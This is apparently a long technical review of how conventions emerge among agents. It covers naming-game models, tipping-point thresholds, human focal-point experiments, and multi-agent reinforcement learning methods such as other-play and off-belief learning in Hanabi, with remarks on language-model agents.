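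The convention that lasts longest isn't always the one with the highest payoff. If an agent who plays B against A earns 1.5 instead of 0, A is the better reply only if more than two thirds of partners play it. It then takes more mistakes to leave B than to leave A, so the group ends up at B most of the time, though everyone would earn more at A. When two options are equally good, such as keeping left or keeping right, the two conventions are equally hard to leave, and accidents early in the group's history decide which one it gets.

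### Learning from one's own payoffs

Young's agents need information about what others have done. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked whether artificial agents could form a convention using only information about their own actions and payoffs.

Shoham and Tennenholtz imagined robots that have worked in a manufacturing plant for five years when a new set of parts arrives. The robots can join the parts with either of two widgets, but if two robots use different widgets, fitting their parts together is expensive. The widgets came out two years after the robots, so the robots' designer could not have written the rule "use widget 1". For this reason, Shoham and Tennenholtz did not let their rules depend on the names of actions. They also ruled out references to particular agents, such as "copy Robot 17", because robots come and go.

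Under their "highest cumulative reward" rule, an agent switches if its other action has earned more in total over some stretch of recent games. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1, a robot that has matched three times and mismatched five times with widget 1 has a total of −2 for it. If the robot has never tried widget 2, its total for widget 2 is 0, so it switches.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that if all agents in such a matching game follow the rule, the probability that they have reached a convention approaches 1 as they keep playing. Once they reach one, they never leave it, because the proof assumes that agents make no mistakes. They also proved that no rule of this kind can guarantee a convention among n agents in fewer than on the order of n log n games. An agent that starts on the wrong action has to play at least once before it can change, and when players are picked at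 random, it takes about n log n games for every agent to have played.

In simulations with 100 agents, their rule came close to this limit. Each of the 4,000 trials consisted of 800 games, an average of 16 per agent. In 3,010 trials, more than 85% of the agents ended up with the same action. That rose to 3,298 trials when agents erased their memory each time they switched actions. Erasing it helped because the old results came from a group that had since changed. Conventions formed more slowly when agents waited longer between decisions.

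How quickly the rule worked depended heavily on the game. It guarantees eventual cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but it took so long that Shoham and Tennenholtz judged it useless in that game for most practical purposes.

In their terms, a convention restricts everyone to the same action, so it can't directly solve the narrow corridor problem. But if the robots can see which of them came from the north, choosing between "north goes first" and "south goes first" is a matching game, and the group could learn which rule to follow the same way it learns a name.

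### Local clusters

In the models so far, except Ellison's ring, any agent could meet any other. When agents meet only their neighbours, small clusters agree quickly, often on different conventions. In *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues placed naming-game agents on lines and grids to study how these clusters change over time.

On a line, a thin border of agents that may know both names separates each pair of neighbouring clusters. The border drifts left and right at random, and a cluster disappears when its two borders meet. A border needs on the order of N² random moves to travel the length of the line. It moves only in games that involve an agent beside it, about one game in N, so full consensus takes on the order of N³ games.

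The table combines these results with Baronchelli's for more irregular networks. It shows how each quantity grows with the number of agents, leaving out constant factors.

| Who can meet whom | Names stored by the whole group at the peak | Games to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | N^1.5 | N^1.5 |
| Neighbours on a line | N | N³ |
| Neighbours on a square grid | N | N² |
| Linked agents in a random network | N | about N^1.4 |

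Agents who interact only with their neighbours on a line store fewer names because they never hear most of the invented ones, but they take longer to agree. Random networks avoid most of this delay because they contain short paths between distant agents. Adding even a few long-distance links to a line eventually speeds up agreement.

An agent deep inside a cluster succeeds in every game and sees no sign that another convention exists. A test on neighbouring agents would therefore show perfect coordination in a group that is still far from consensus.

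Some kinds of learning can make the split permanent. In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lipowska and Lipowski, 2018), agents add weight to a word every time they say or hear it, and they favour heavily weighted words more than in proportion to their weight. On a 100 × 100 grid, nearly every agent developed a strong preference for one of two words, but the patches of agents using different words soon stopped changing. Groups also failed to reach a global consensus in random networks where agents had two or three neighbours on average, but they reached one with ten. After many games, an agent's weights are so lopsided that it can hardly change its habit. Occasionally replacing an agent with a new one that had no habits restarted the process.

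### How large a minority can overturn a convention

In the naming game, an established convention is permanent unless some agents refuse to follow it. The critical mass is the smallest share of agents that can overturn the convention by always using an alternative.

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analyzed how a committed minority affects a naming game with two names, A and B. Everyone starts with B except a share p of committed agents, who always say A. An ordinary agent that hears A from one of them then knows both names. If it hears B next, it drops A, which keeps undoing a small minority's progress. With more committed agents, an ordinary agent is more likely to hear A twice in a row and drop B, after which it spreads A too.

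The critical mass was about 10%. Just below it, a large group stays in a mixture where roughly 65% of agents still hold only B, while just above it B disappears. In a group where anyone can meet anyone, the time to full adoption of A grows exponentially with group size below the critical mass but only logarithmically above it. In a large group, a 5% minority would therefore take impractically long to convert everyone else, while a 15% minority would do so quickly.

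The threshold depends on how agents learn. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, studied agents that remember the last M names they heard and say the most frequent one. Their method gives an exact answer for M = 3. Let r be the share of all utterances that are A. An ordinary agent says A if at least two of its three memories are A, which has probability 3r² − 2r³. Committed agents always say A, so in a steady state

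r = p + (1 − p)(3r² − 2r³).

One solution is r = 1, where everyone says A. Any other solution must satisfy

p = r(1 − 2r) / ((1 − r)(1 + 2r)).

For r between 0 and ½, the right-hand side has a maximum of 1/9, at r = ¼. If the committed share is above 1/9, or about 11%, the only steady state left is the one where everyone says A.

The critical mass rises with memory:

| Names each agent remembers | Critical mass |
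|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 25 | 31% |
| Unlimited | approaches 50% |

With one or two memories, any committed minority wins eventually, however small it is.

Other changes also shift the threshold. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for naming games in which agents differ in commitment. According to *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), a smaller minority is enough when the rest of the group holds more varied opinions. Xie and colleagues found a slightly lower tipping point in sparse random networks, and Zhang (2013), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, also found a shift in such networks. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011) analyses the case in which the convention has committed defenders as well.

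The existence of a sharp threshold seems more robust than any particular value for it. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim added two adjustable parameters to the model and still found a threshold (*Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, 2014). The often-quoted 10% comes from one set of rules, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a group that learns differently. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes how researchers later looked for a tipping point in groups of people by adding bots that pushed a new name.

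### Assumptions that language models may break

*Names are interchangeable.* In the naming game, a new name has no advantage except the luck of who says it and when. Language models may favour some names because of their training. Copies of one model might all start with the same name and agree at once, or a shared preference might break ties like the one after game 4. Either would speed up agreement within a group, but groups built on different models could each quickly settle on a different name.

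*Errors are independent.* The ten agents in the earlier example hardly ever left A because seven separate mistakes had to happen at once. If they were copies of one model, a confusing message sent to all of them might make them all err together. If this happened in 1% of rounds and they made no other mistakes, each convention would last 100 rounds on average, and the group would spend half its time at B. Errors may also be more common under one convention than the other. If the agents erred independently in 1% of their choices at A but in fewer than about 0.03% at B, they would play B more often than A.

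The theory assumes a fixed learning rule, which LLM agents may not follow. An LLM agent has no built-in instruction to delete its other names after a success. How it responds to past games depends on the model, the prompt and how much of the record it can see, and it may change its approach once it works out what the group is doing. If agents followed the majority of the encounters in their record, a developer who lengthened that record from three encounters to 25 would nearly triple the critical mass, from 11% to 31%.

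## Experiments with people

Schelling asked 42 people to match a partner on heads or tails, and 36 chose heads. By the coordination index, two of them drawn at random would match 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. But the count alone doesn't show that they chose heads in order to match, since they may just have liked heads.

### Picking and matching

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated the two explanations by asking two groups the same questions. One group of 88 people wrote down any answer they liked. The other group of 90 tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. The table shows each group's most common answer to six of the questions.

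| Question | Picking freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | heads, 76% | heads, 87% |
| A flower | rose, 35% | rose, 67% |
| A colour | blue, 39% | red, 59% |
| A number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
| A boy's name | John, 9% | John, 50% |
| A day of the year | 25 December, 6% | 25 December, 44% |

Heads was the most common choice even among people with no reason to match a partner, so Schelling's result owes less to coordination than it seems to. The other questions give better evidence of coordination. Hardly anyone who picked freely wrote "John", but half of those trying to match did. For colours and numbers, the most common answer changed when people were trying to match, so they were not just giving their own preference and hoping their partner shared it.

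Most of these answers work only among people with a similar background. "John" is a poor choice if the partner comes from a country where few boys have that name. The experiment did not pair people across cultures, so in the terms used for AI agents, it is closer to a self-play test than to a cross-play test.

### Predicting a partner or looking for a rule

People could switch from writing 7 to writing 1 by predicting that others would write 1, as in cognitive hierarchy theory, or by looking for a rule that would work best if everybody followed it, as in team reasoning.

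Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, added a third instruction to tell these two methods apart. Some participants picked an answer freely, some guessed what a partner had picked, and some tried to coordinate. If people coordinate by predicting what others would pick, the answers under "coordinate" should resemble those under "guess". If many people trying to coordinate choose an option that few guess, they are probably following a rule. Aharon and colleagues, who later gave the questions to language models, report a human sample of around 50, with 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. They found that people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham set.

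The Dutch answers fit team reasoning, while the English answers fit people predicting what a partner would choose. One Dutch list consisted of Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% guessed Mannheim, but 44% chose it when they tried to coordinate, presumably because it is the only one that isn't a capital. One English list consisted of Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais is the only one that isn't a capital, but 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose Paris when they tried to coordinate.

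Bardsley and colleagues took this as a sign of skill, since most people in each place had found a method that the others there were using. That reading may be too generous, because two Dutch participants would both have chosen Mannheim only about 19% of the time (0.44²), and two English participants would both have chosen Paris about 37% of the time. The researchers also used different lists in the two cities, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody knows how well a Dutch participant would have done with an English partner.

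Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, tested whether famous options distract people from a clue they can see. They offered business students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same card as a partner. Two of the three cards named American presidents and the third named a Chinese city. The students shuffled their cards first, so they could not coordinate by choosing the first one. Other students were offered $5 for finding the option that differed from the rest.

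| Options | Chose the city to match | Pairs that match | Chose the city as the odd one out | Pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% | 87% | 76% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Shanghai | 38% | 33% | 92% | 87% |
| Washington, Lincoln, Tianjin | 22% | 34% | 80% | 65% |

(The matching rates are Gneezy and Rottenstreich's normalised indices divided by three, the number of options.)

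With two obscure presidents, most students chose the city. With Washington and Lincoln, they did no better than chance, although nearly everyone who looked for the odd one out could identify it. A player therefore has to notice a clue and also expect the partner to use it rather than another, such as fame, which here pointed to two or three options. The instruction "find the odd one out" nearly doubled the matching rate in the last row and more than doubled it in the row above.

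### When the players want different things

In all these experiments, a match was worth the same to both players whichever option they matched on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich varied the payoffs in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing unless they matched. X is the more salient label, perhaps because it comes first. In three of the four versions, player 1 earned more from matching on Y and player 2 more from matching on X.

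| Payoff from a match: less favoured / favoured option | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 / $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 / $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 / $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 / $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs cut the matching rate from 64% to 38%, below the 50% expected if both players had tossed coins. Average earnings per player fell from about $3.20 to about $1.90, though each player would have earned at least $5 if both had always chosen X.

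When the difference was ten cents, most players chose the option their partner preferred, so pairs often failed to coordinate because both gave way. When it was a dollar or more, most chose the option they preferred themselves, and pairs often failed because both insisted.

Unequal payoffs in effect turned a matching game into a role-splitting game like the narrow corridor, since the players match only when one insists and the other gives way. The labels X and Y would still solve the problem if both players ignored who gained more. But once they start thinking about who should give way, two players who reason alike will both insist or both give way, and so fail to match.

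van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked at that reasoning directly. They had 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg play these games in teams of two. Each student sent a teammate a suggested choice with a written explanation, and later the computer took one teammate's final decision at random as the team's choice. Since the message was the only way to influence the teammate, students had a reason to explain themselves fully. Three research assistants then classified the messages.

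When payoffs were equal, many students reasoned as a team or started from the labels. One chose X "because it is in first place". When payoffs differed, most first assumed that an unreflective player would go for the higher payoff, and then worked out a reply. One student, in the version with the smallest difference (four euro cents), wrote that "one can also give in" and expected the other team to think so too. The student therefore suggested X, which paid their own team more. But if the other team had also expected its opponents to give in, it would have chosen Y, and both teams would have earned nothing.

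Matching rates in these games were similar to those Crawford and colleagues had found. This makes the drop more credible than if only one experiment had shown it, especially since van Elten and Penczynski gave every student all the games in varying orders, whereas Crawford and colleagues used separate groups.

Payoffs can spoil a clue even when the players' interests don't conflict. In another of the games, a pie had two similar slices that paid each player 6 and a third, differently coloured slice that paid each player 5. Players who both choose the odd slice are certain to get 5 each, while players who both choose at random between the similar slices match half the time and average 3. One student chose the odd slice because it was distinct, and another told a teammate to ignore it as "unattractive". Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality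 reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with this structure, in which two of three equilibria are alike. They found that people are less inclined to reason as a team when the best plan for the team pays everyone less than the other equilibria, and more inclined to do so when it divides the payoff more equally.

This matters for AI agents with different principals (the people or organisations they act for). Suppose two scheduling assistants must each reserve ten o'clock or eleven o'clock for a call, and can't exchange messages first. If neither user minds which, both assistants can take the earlier slot. If one user slightly prefers ten and the other slightly prefers eleven, each assistant has a reason to consider whose preference should win, and they may no longer both choose the earlier slot. Missing the call could be far worse than having it at the less preferred time.

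Developers could help agents avoid the human mistake by telling them to ignore small differences in payoff when a clear label is available. But this rule helps an agent only if the other agent also follows it, and a principal who always gets the smaller payoff under the rule may want to change it. Two agents built from the same model have no obvious advantage here, because they are likely to both yield or both hold out.

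### Do higher stakes help?

The sums in these experiments are small, and some of the choices are hypothetical. In another game, about skyscrapers in Chicago, Crawford and colleagues told students to "imagine" that they were playing with a student from the University of Chicago. People might take more care if the choice mattered.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes made players coordinate on the salient label more often when both earned the same from any match. When their payoffs differed, higher stakes made no difference, and matching rates stayed close to what players would achieve by randomising independently in equilibrium. With payoffs of $5 and $6, the equilibrium rate is 60/121, or just under 50%.

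Small stakes probably lead experimenters to underestimate how well people coordinate when their interests coincide, but they don't account for people's failures to coordinate when their interests differ. Even the larger sums used in laboratories are modest, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people behave when their jobs or safety are at stake.

### From pairs to whole groups

All of these games end after a single choice. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) tested whether repeated choices made in pairs could produce a convention in a whole group, as they do in the naming game.

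The researchers recruited participants online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, the software paired neighbours in a network, and both typed a name for the face at the same time. If the names matched, each player earned $0.50. If not, each lost $0.25, though no balance could fall below zero. Both players then saw what the other had typed and moved on to another partner. Participants didn't know how many people were in their group or how many partners they had, and they earned nothing for agreement across the group.

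The groups differed only in who could meet whom. Depending on the group, people could meet four neighbours in a ring-like network, four neighbours chosen at random, or anyone in the group. The results below are for groups of 24.

| | Four neighbours, ring-like or random | Anyone can meet anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | pairs in some ring-like groups matched half the time by round 4 | pairs matched less often |
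| Later rounds | average success stayed at or below 75% after 25 rounds | success reached 100% |
| Most popular name | used by 33% of the group on average | used by everyone between rounds 20 and 22 |

People with only four neighbours quickly agreed with those near them and then had little reason to change. In the fully mixed groups, repeated early failures kept people from settling on a local favourite, and one name eventually spread to everyone. The same pattern appeared in groups of 48. A single fully mixed group of 96 also reached a convention, in about as many rounds as the groups of 24. In the minimal naming game, a group four times as large needs about twice as many games per member. People may therefore adjust faster than the model's simple agents, but one group is weak evidence for that.

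In every trial where participants could make up their own names, they proposed more names than there were people in the group, so they did not just fall back on a popular one. Centola and Baronchelli also ran trials in which everyone chose from the same ten names, shuffled separately for each person, and got indistinguishable results.

This is the best human evidence that a group can form a convention without an arbiter. The software paired the players and paid them, but it had no preferred name, and no player saw a count of the group's choices. The evidence from the networks that failed to agree is weaker. The trials lasted about 30 rounds on average, and the theory predicts that such groups would eventually agree, so the experiment shows only that they were slow to do so.

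The choice of a name was also artificially easy, because nobody had a stake in a particular name and the only risk in switching was a mismatch. Crawford and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a group would agree as smoothly if half its members earned ten cents more from one name, but Centola and Baronchelli did not test this.

### A quarter of the group

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, used a similar naming game to find out how many people it takes to overturn a convention. They ran ten groups of 20 to 30 people, with 194 participants in all. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added planted members who always used the same alternative. These members made up 15% to 35% of the group.

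The old name survived in groups where planted members made up less than 25% of the group, but most of the other participants switched to the new name when that share was 25% or more. In one comparison, adding a single planted member was enough to turn failure into success.

The sharp change is better evidence for the theory of critical mass than the exact figure is. In a group of 20, each person makes up 5% of the group, so ten groups of this size can't show precisely where the threshold is. The figure also depends on how people learn. In Wyse and Foxall's model, a critical mass of 25% would be consistent with agents that remember more than five names but fewer than 25.

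The convention in each group was also only minutes old, and participants could drop it without redoing any earlier work. Programmers who have written thousands of files in one format would lose much more by switching, so a committed minority of one quarter might not be enough to get the rest to switch.

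## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can start without the shared language and lifelong habits that people brought to these naming experiments. Researchers can watch the agents' signals acquire meanings, then pair the agents with partners they didn't train with to find out how much of their success came from learning together.

### How a signal acquires a meaning

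David Lewis introduced the signalling game in the same 1969 book as his definition of convention. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and picks a signal, which initially has no meaning. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an action. Both win if the action is right for the state.

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. The sender knows which, and switches on a red or a green lamp. The receiver sees the lamp and opens a door. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a simple way for them to learn, using urns. The sender has one urn for each position of the parcel, and the receiver has one for each colour of lamp. Every urn starts with one ball for each option. Each player draws a ball from the urn that matches the parcel's position or the lamp's colour, and does what the ball shows. Both then return their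 balls, and each adds another of the same kind if the receiver found the parcel.

A run might begin like this:

| Round | Parcel | Lamp | Door opened | Sender's urn for left (red : green) | Sender's urn for right (red : green) | Receiver's urn for red (left : right) | Receiver's urn for green (left : right) | Chance of winning next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
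| 1 | left | red | left | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 51% |
| 2 | right | red | left | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 51% |
| 3 | right | green | right | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 56% |
| 4 | left | red | left | 3 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 3 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 59% |

The sender drew red by luck in round 1, and the win made both players more likely to repeat what they had done. After four rounds, red had begun to mean "left". Barrett (2006) reports that with two equally likely states, this kind of learning always approaches a perfect code. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed the same game and urn scheme mathematically in *Learning to signal*.

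If the sender had drawn green in round 1 and the receiver had still opened the left door, green would have begun to mean "left". Every run has an equally likely mirror image with the colours swapped, so the two codes emerge equally often. Two players always win if they have the same code and always lose if they have opposite codes, so choosing a code is a matching game like the wide corridor. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) credits Brian Skyrms with the idea that meaning comes from this symmetry breaking. If many pairs learned separately and then swapped partners, they would win half the time on average, no more than if the lamp were broken.

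Learners can also get stuck on a poor code when there are more than two states. The sender may use one signal for two states, so the receiver has to guess between them. In Barrett's simulations, 9.6% of runs failed to reach a perfect code with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Failures were more likely when some states were more common than others, and less likely when players also learned from their losses.

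### Codes invented by neural networks

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained two neural networks, a sender and a receiver, to play a signalling game with photographs. In each game, both networks saw two pictures of different objects, drawn from 463 kinds such as cats, apples and cars. Only the sender knew which picture was the target. It sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and both networks received a reward of 1 if the receiver pointed to the target. After 50,000 training games, they succeeded at least 99% of the time.

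The symbols only partly matched human categories. One sender used 58 of its 100 symbols. The researchers grouped the objects by the symbol this sender used most often for each object, and 46% of objects belonged to the most common category, such as weapons or mammals, in their group. Assigning the symbols at random would have given 19%. Another type of sender used only two symbols, roughly for living and non-living things, and succeeded just as often. Two symbols can be enough because the receiver only has to choose between two pictures.

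*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such codes could describe new objects. An answering agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values. A questioning agent had to report two of these attributes after asking two one-symbol questions. The agents trained on 80% of the 64 possible objects and then had to describe the rest.

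| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Correct on familiar objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, like a serial number, which was useless for an object it had never seen. With four symbols and no memory, it had to use the symbols consistently. For example, whenever the question was about colour, 1 meant blue.

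There were only about 13 new objects, but the differences are large. Even the best of these codes would not help with an unfamiliar partner, because another pair trained in the same way might use 1 for red.

In these games, success proves that the receiver uses the signals, since it has no other way to find out what the sender knows. Success doesn't prove this in every task. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had two agents exchange messages and then act at the same time, in games whose payoffs changed at random every round. Each agent's messages predicted its next action, which researchers often take as a sign of communication.

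Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. Each agent's original messages still predicted its own actions about as well as before. In games with two actions per player, the measure of this link was 0.198 with scrambling and 0.202 without. Altering messages between normally trained agents had almost no effect on the listener in 89% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games.

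The link was a side effect of each agent using the same layers of its network to choose its action and its message, which let information about the action leak into the message. With separate networks, the measure fell to 0.028. The listener could already see the payoffs and could predict its partner's action about as well without the message. When the payoffs never changed, agents with some interests in common each settled on a single action and did not learn to communicate.

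A log of AI agents announcing their plans and then carrying them out doesn't prove that the announcements coordinated them. A better test is to alter some of the messages and see whether the other agents act differently.

Some recent work has moved from picture games to tasks closer to those early humans faced. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), for example, studies language that emerges when agents forage together. Other work improves the receiver. The usual urn-based receiver learns a two-part message as a single signal, so it can't use one part if the other is missing. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* presents receivers that learn what each part means, though they still learn this from a particular sender.

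### Other-play

A high score from joint training can be misleading about how well agents coordinate with partners from other training runs. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained speakers to direct listeners to one of three landmarks using 20 symbols. Agents that trained together did well, while speakers and listeners from different runs did badly. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. If all were equally likely, two separate runs would produce the same code about once in 6,840 attempts.

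Hu and colleagues changed one detail of their ten-lever game to show how agents could avoid this problem. Nine levers still pay 1.0 if both players choose the same one, but the tenth pays only 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. Agents that have not trained together match one time in nine if they also aim for 1.0, so they average 0.11. But the tenth lever is the only one they can single out without labels, and they get 0.9 if they both choose it.

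The pie game from the experiments with people had nearly the same structure, and some players avoided the odd slice because of its lower payoff.

Self-play looks for the strategies π¹ and π² that give the highest average reward, J(π¹, π²). Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, looks for the strategies that maximise

E_{φ∼Φ} [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

Here Φ is the set of all relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ is one of them, picked at random. In the lever game, each relabelling shuffles only the nine equal levers. If both strategies are "pull lever 3", the shuffle makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average reward is 1/9. If both are "pull the 0.9 lever", the shuffle changes nothing and the reward is 0.9. That lever would still be the better choice if its reward were only 0.12, which is more than 1/9.

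With ten identical levers, other-play does no better than random choice, because no option is unique. Hu and colleagues proved that if one agent uses other-play, its partner can't do better than to use it too. The proof assumes that players have no labels to go by. People who could see numbers on the levers might do better by all pulling number 1.

In Hanabi, the relabellings are the ways of swapping the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours in its own random order, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. A private code in which a red hint means "discard your first card" then stops working. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods:

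| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are worth playing or discarding. It helped more than other-play when each was used alone, so arbitrary use of particular colours was only part of the problem. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours can't disrupt that code, because the code treats all colours alike.

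Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample is small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

Other-play requires the game's symmetries as input. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them instead, including some equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

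### Off-belief learning

An agent can also avoid private codes by inferring nothing from its partner's choices. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can leave a lamp off or switch it on without penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

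Agents trained by self-play use the lamp, and about half learn the opposite code from the rest. They earn 10 with a partner that has the same code and lose 10 otherwise.

An off-belief agent chooses its best move on the assumption that all past moves came from a fixed strategy, usually random play, and that all future moves will come from the strategy it is now learning. In this game, it works out as follows:

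1. Bob sees the lamp. If Alice switched it at random, it tells him nothing about the animal, so guessing would earn 0 on average. He takes the 0.5.
2. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly.
3. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes it.

Separate training runs reach the same answer because the assumption about past moves is fixed in advance. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning doesn't lead to it. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random even after he has seen the animal, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. At higher levels, the agents go back to signalling with the lamp in an arbitrary code.

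Researchers can repeat the procedure, using the strategy from one level as the assumption about past moves at the next. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Method | With training partner | With agents from other runs | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

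At level 1, the agents use no conventions. A hint that a card is green means only that it is green, whereas human players might take it to mean that the card is safe to play. Giving up conventions lowers the agents' score by about three points, so they can still earn most of the possible score in Hanabi. Agents at higher levels make up nearly all of the difference because they can assume that a partner had sensible reasons for earlier moves.

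Off-belief learning also requires players to move in turn. When they act at the same time, designers have to impose an order, and their choice may change the result. Even with an order imposed, the method fails in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so each of the nine levers is worth 0.1 on average and the odd lever is worth 0.09. Both players therefore choose among the nine and average 0.11. The agents also can't adapt to a partner during a game, as people often do.

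### More randomness in training

Some failures in this research came from how a method was applied. Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi in 2020, but agents that had not trained together did not score well. Cui, Hu and colleagues made the method competitive in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) by training all the levels at the same time.

Ordinary self-play also performed better than its reputation suggested. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) changed a standard setting that rewards an agent during training for spreading its choices over many actions. After training, the agents always took the action with the highest probability under their policy.

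The reward counteracts the kind of snowballing seen in the urns. Forkel and colleagues give the example of two players who each choose from three options. They get 2 points if both choose option 1 or both choose option 2, lose 2 if one chooses option 1 and the other option 2, and get 1 if either chooses option 3.

Against a partner who chooses at random, option 3 gives an average reward of 1, and each of the others gives 1/3. But if both players happen to favour option 1 early in training, its average reward rises, so they favour it more. A large enough reward for randomness weakens these early preferences before they can grow. Every run then ends up preferring option 3, so agents that didn't train together can rely on it.

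Forkel and colleagues proved that, for any such game, if the reward is strong enough, idealised learning arrives at the same strategy wherever it starts, and that this strategy treats symmetric options alike. An earlier version of the proof also covered learning from noisy estimates, as happens in practice, but they found a mistake in that part and now offer it only as a conjecture.

The effect in Hanabi was large, especially with more players:

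| Players | Other runs, weak reward for randomness | Other runs, strong reward | Training partners, strong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

In two-player games, agents paired with strangers scored slightly higher than the 24.30 that off-belief agents reached in the same study. Much of the trouble that self-play agents have with strangers in Hanabi therefore comes from a training setting, and specialised methods are not the only way to fix it.

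Rewarding randomness doesn't always work. In the card game Yokai, the gap between playing with partners and playing with strangers closed only when the reward for randomness was so strong that the agents could hardly learn to play. A version of the cat-and-dog game shows how this can happen. Removing the barrier carries a penalty of 8, so it earns 10 − 8 = 2 if Bob then guesses correctly, while ending the game earns 1. But if Bob has to act partly at random during training, he will often guess wrongly even when he can see the animal, so Alice learns to end the game. The method also fails in the lever game, for much the same reason as off-belief learning does, because a partner who acts almost at random makes the nine levers look slightly better than the odd one.

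Forkel and colleagues also found that a stronger reward improved scores between strangers on the standard layouts of Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game. Overcooked V2 (2025), the redesigned version that Chirra and colleagues used, includes a harder layout in which partners must form a convention during play.

### Joining a group that already has a convention

A newcomer to an established group can watch how its members behave instead of guessing what a stranger would do. Lerer and Peysakhovich studied how much it needs to see. In one of their games, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent that had learned one convention did badly among nine that had learned the other.

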